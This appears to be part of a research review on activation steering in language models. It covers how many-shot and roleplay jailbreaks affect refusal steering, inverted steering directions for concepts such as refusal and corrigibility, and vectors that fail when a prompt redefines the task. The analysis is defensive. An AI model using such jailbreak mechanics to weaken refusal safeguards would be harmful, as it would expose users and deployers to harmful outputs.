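A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with examples of an assistant doing what it is supposed to avoid. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* tested this attack on Gemma-3-12B, using question-and-answer pairs that broke the system prompt's rules. The test used 20 rules that code could check. Because the prompts were long, steering was applied only to the last 100 prompt tokens and the answer.

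As the number of examples grew, steering kept its effect much better than a written instruction placed before the user's message, and about as well as one placed after it. More examples did not further reduce fluency or relevance to the request. The vector may have kept working in these long prompts because it was still added directly to the tokens closest to the answer and to the answer itself.

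This is encouraging for refusal steering, but the evidence is indirect. The vectors suppressed rule-based behaviours rather than harmful answers, and they were trained on pairs of preferred and undesired responses instead of being computed as a difference in means. A many-shot jailbreak for harmful requests could also weaken the model's own refusal signal, as shorter templates do, so a vector might be too weak to make the model refuse even if it kept its full effect.

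Many-shot prompts and ordinary long documents may cause different problems for steering. The examples in a many-shot prompt push the model towards a particular behaviour, while an ordinary document may only separate the request from the system prompt or take up some of the model's attention.

Conditional steering has another weakness with either kind of input, because a long document dilutes the request in the CAST detector's average even more than a jailbreak template does.

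## When does steering push the model the wrong way?

A steering vector can push a model the wrong way for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

- The direction may be backwards for the whole concept. Adding it then suppresses the concept on average, and reversing its sign fixes the problem.
- The direction may suit some inputs and not others. It can still help on average, and reversing its sign would only swap which inputs go wrong.
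- The push may stay the same while the prompt changes what it means. Suppose a company uses a chat model as a content filter and tells it to answer "No" if a message is safe to publish. A refusal vector that makes "No" more likely would then approve harmful messages.

Backwards directions and mixed inputs both occur on ordinary prompts. The evidence on prompts that redefine the task comes from a small test with word tasks.

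### Seven ways to build the same vector

Braun and colleagues varied the prompts they used to build steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat. For each of 36 traits, they built seven vectors from 250 two-option questions. The training prompts used different combinations of three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction for or against the trait, and five worked examples. The test questions always had the same plain format.

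All seven kinds of vector raised the log-odds of the trait answer on average across the 36 traits, and none was clearly the best. But at a strength of 1, they lowered the log-odds for 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the kind of training prompt. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across traits, much like the anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues found. For the six traits hardest to steer, some kinds of vector also lowered the average log-odds.

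Vectors for the same trait often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. One likely reason is that some training prompts stop just before the model chooses an answer, while others already contain the answer. The vectors still had similar effects, so if a new system prompt produces a vector with a different direction, that doesn't mean the old vector has stopped working.

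### Why agreement between training pairs matters

Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each training pair's activation difference, $\Delta_i$, and the steering vector $v$, which is the average of these differences. Traits with a higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering pushed the model the wrong way.

An invented example with four training pairs per trait shows why. All the differences have the same length, about 2.24.

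| | Consistent trait | Mixed trait |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1), (2, −1) | (2, 1), (2, −1), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) |
| Steering vector | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Average cosine with the vector | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Effect on each input | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Average effect | 4 | 0.25 |

If the model's answer depends on how far steering moves the activation along each input's own difference $\Delta_i$, the effect on that input is the dot product $v \cdot \Delta_i$. For the mixed trait, the vector helps on average but has the wrong effect on half of the inputs. A higher strength would increase both the right and wrong effects.

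Under the same assumption, the average effect on the training data can never be negative:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v\cdot\Delta_i = v\cdot v = \lVert v\rVert^2$$

A positive average is therefore weak evidence that a vector is reliable. A new system prompt could also change the average. If it made most inputs behave like the last two in the mixed group, the average effect would approach −0.5 with the same vector. Braun and colleagues did not test such a change.

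In a follow-up master's thesis posted in 2026, which used the same model and traits, Braun found that the lengths of the differences are also informative. Differences that disagree partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector short. In the example, a typical difference is 1.1 times as long as the steering vector for the consistent trait and 4.5 times as long for the mixed one. In the real data, this ratio was visibly higher for traits that were hard to steer.

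Vectors for easily steered traits also became stable with fewer training pairs. For most traits, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. But when Braun and colleagues used only 5 to 30 pairs, chance variation between vectors hid any difference between the prompt types. AdaSteer's directions come from groups of 5 to 15 requests, so they could have the same problem, although refusal may be more consistent than many of the 36 traits.

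A developer can check how well the activation differences agree before steering, because the check requires only the training activations. But high agreement on plain prompts doesn't guarantee high agreement inside a persona or jailbreak template.

### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

A direction can separate the two groups of training data very well and still have the wrong sign for steering. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such directions in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They studied five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, preference for short-term rewards, refusal and truthfulness.

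They computed a difference-in-means direction from the output of each attention head, not from the residual stream. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that an example with the concept lies further along the direction than an example without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). They kept heads with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) and steered each one at more than 40 strengths, ignoring strengths that broke the output.

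For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, Torop and colleagues chose three directions with strong inverted effects and three with strong normal effects, then tested all of them on held-out questions. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model chose wealth-seeking answers less and less often as the steering strength increased. They found inverted directions in all three models and for all five concepts, but because they searched for the strongest cases, these 45 directions don't show how common the problem is.

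Braun and colleagues found that steering tends to be unreliable when the two groups are poorly separated. Checking for poor separation could easily miss inverted directions, because they separate the groups well. A developer therefore has to test what happens when the vector is added, as Arditi and colleagues did when they chose their refusal vectors. Methods that choose where to steer by detection alone skip this test, so they could choose an inverted direction.

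Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gives another reason to distinguish detecting a concept from controlling it. A trained probe could predict the next item in a sequence, such as a day of the week, from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B with 91% accuracy. But applying the model's output matrix to the activations recovered none of the answers until layer 18. Steering such factual concepts had little or no effect at the middle layer but worked at late layers. Billa argues that a vector works when the output matrix turns it into a higher score for the target word. This explains why steering may have no effect, but not fully why its effect would consistently reverse.

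### Checking the sign in later layers

Generating and scoring answers for every head would be slow, so Torop and colleagues look for a quicker sign of inversion inside the model. They steer one head and measure how the outputs of later heads move along those heads' own directions for the same concept. For one later head, the response at strength $\alpha$ is

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{mean}\big[(r_\alpha - r_0)\cdot\mu\big]}{\text{SD}\big[r_0\cdot\mu\big]}$$

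Here $r_0$ and $r_\alpha$ are the later head's outputs without and with steering, and $\mu$ is its concept direction. Dividing by the standard deviation (SD) across questions makes the values comparable between heads.

In an invented example, the later head's position along $\mu$ has a standard deviation of 2. Steering the earlier head at strength 5 lowers the position by 1 on average, and steering at −5 raises it by 1. Dividing these changes by the standard deviation gives responses of −0.5 and +0.5, so the slope is −0.1 per unit of strength. Torop and colleagues average this slope over all later heads that detect the concept well and call the result the "spoof score". A negative score suggests that the steered direction is inverted.

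The measurement uses the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. For corrigibility in Gemma, it took about 3 seconds per steering strength, while generating steered open-ended answers took 2 minutes 50 seconds.

The sign of the score correctly classified 81% of the 90 directions, which had been chosen for their clear effects. The score worked better on the clearest ones, so it is probably less accurate on typical heads. Torop and colleagues treat the response in later heads as a symptom of inversion and do not claim it is the cause.

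They then used the score to correct inference-time intervention (ITI), an older method that picks the heads that best detect a concept and steers them all with the same sign. Reversing the sign for heads with negative scores improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments by 0.9% to 138%, though the smallest gains could be noise. The experiments tested both promoting and suppressing each concept in each model, and all three exceptions were in Qwen.

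The table shows truthfulness scores for Gemma, which scored 0.71 without steering.

| Method | Attempt to promote truthfulness | Attempt to suppress truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ITI with corrected signs | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Ordinary ITI did not promote truthfulness, and trying to suppress truthfulness with it slightly raised the score. The two methods differed in more than sign, however, because Torop and colleagues chose the number of heads and the strength separately for each. To promote truthfulness, they steered 16 heads at a strength of 0.25, the lowest available, with ordinary ITI, but eight heads at a strength of 8 with the corrected version. Heads with opposite effects may have made stronger steering useless until the signs were corrected.

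### When the prompt reassigns the answers

Correcting a steering vector's sign in advance can't help if the right sign depends on the prompt. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a steering effect follows a change in what the answers mean. They used function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of a few attention heads while a model performs a demonstrated task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They ran the tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without chat templates.

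The test kept the word task the same but swapped which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the label assignment on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%. If a vector carried a general signal for "correct answer", it should favour whichever label the prompt made correct.

Let $g_0$ be the amount by which steering shifts the model towards label 0, and away from label 1, when label 0 is correct. Let $g_1$ be the same shift towards label 0 when label 1 is correct. Shih and colleagues split the effect into two parts:

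$$S = \frac{g_0-g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0+g_1}{2}$$

$S$ is the part of the steering effect that follows the correct answer, and $T$ is the part that stays with the same label. If steering shifts the model by +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, then $S=1$ and $T=0$. If it shifts the model by +1 in both cases, then $S=0$ and $T=1$.

The table gives the published averages for $S$ and $T$, along with the shifts they imply. Negative shifts favour label 1.

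| Model | $S$ | $T$ | Shift when label 0 is correct | Shift when label 1 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.32 | −1.09 | −1.41 | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.25 | +0.23 | −0.03 | +0.48 |

In Qwen, steering favoured label 1 under both assignments, so it helped when label 1 was correct and hurt when label 0 was correct. In Llama, it had almost no effect when label 0 was correct and favoured label 0 when label 1 was correct. The negative values of $S$ mean that, averaged over the two assignments, steering pushed both models away from the correct label. $S$ became more negative when the analysis included only pairs that the unsteered model got right under both assignments, so Llama's weaker ability to follow the assignments doesn't explain this result.

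The unsteered models mostly adapted to the prompt's definitions, but the steering effect did not. The labels were arbitrary from the start, so this was not a case of a vector working with one set of labels and then failing with another.

The effects of some internal edits do change with the prompt. Shih and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They changed the activation at one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

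Function vectors seem to work differently. In one task per model, chosen because steering worked well there, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical change produced by a prompt with correct examples in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the length of that typical change, almost no effect remained. Steering can therefore succeed without putting the model into the state that a suitable prompt would produce, which may be why its effect doesn't adapt to new definitions.

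A refusal vector could have a similar weakness if part of its effect is tied to particular words, such as "I cannot". In a roleplay where the character always starts with a disclaimer, the vector might make the disclaimer more likely without making the model decline. That would fit Bosco and Srinivasan's finding that some steered replies began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, although they did not test this explanation.

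### Refusal under a jailbreak

Only the reversals in the label test depended on a change to the steered model's prompt. Braun and colleagues found reversals on plain questions, and Torop and colleagues found inverted directions on ordinary questions too. Nine of the 45 inverted directions concerned refusal, three in each model, so a refusal direction can be inverted even without a jailbreak.

None of these experiments added a refusal vector to a harmful request inside a jailbreak template. The closest evidence comes from defences that scored worse than no defence, such as the refusal edit that made roleplay attacks more successful in Mistral-7B. The vector may have pushed the model away from refusing there, or steering may have disrupted the model's refusals in some other way.

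Subtracting the same vector would help distinguish these explanations. If adding it increases harmful answers and subtracting it reduces them, the push has probably reversed. If both increase harmful answers, disruption is more likely. Repeating the test on the same requests without the template would show whether the template caused the reversal.
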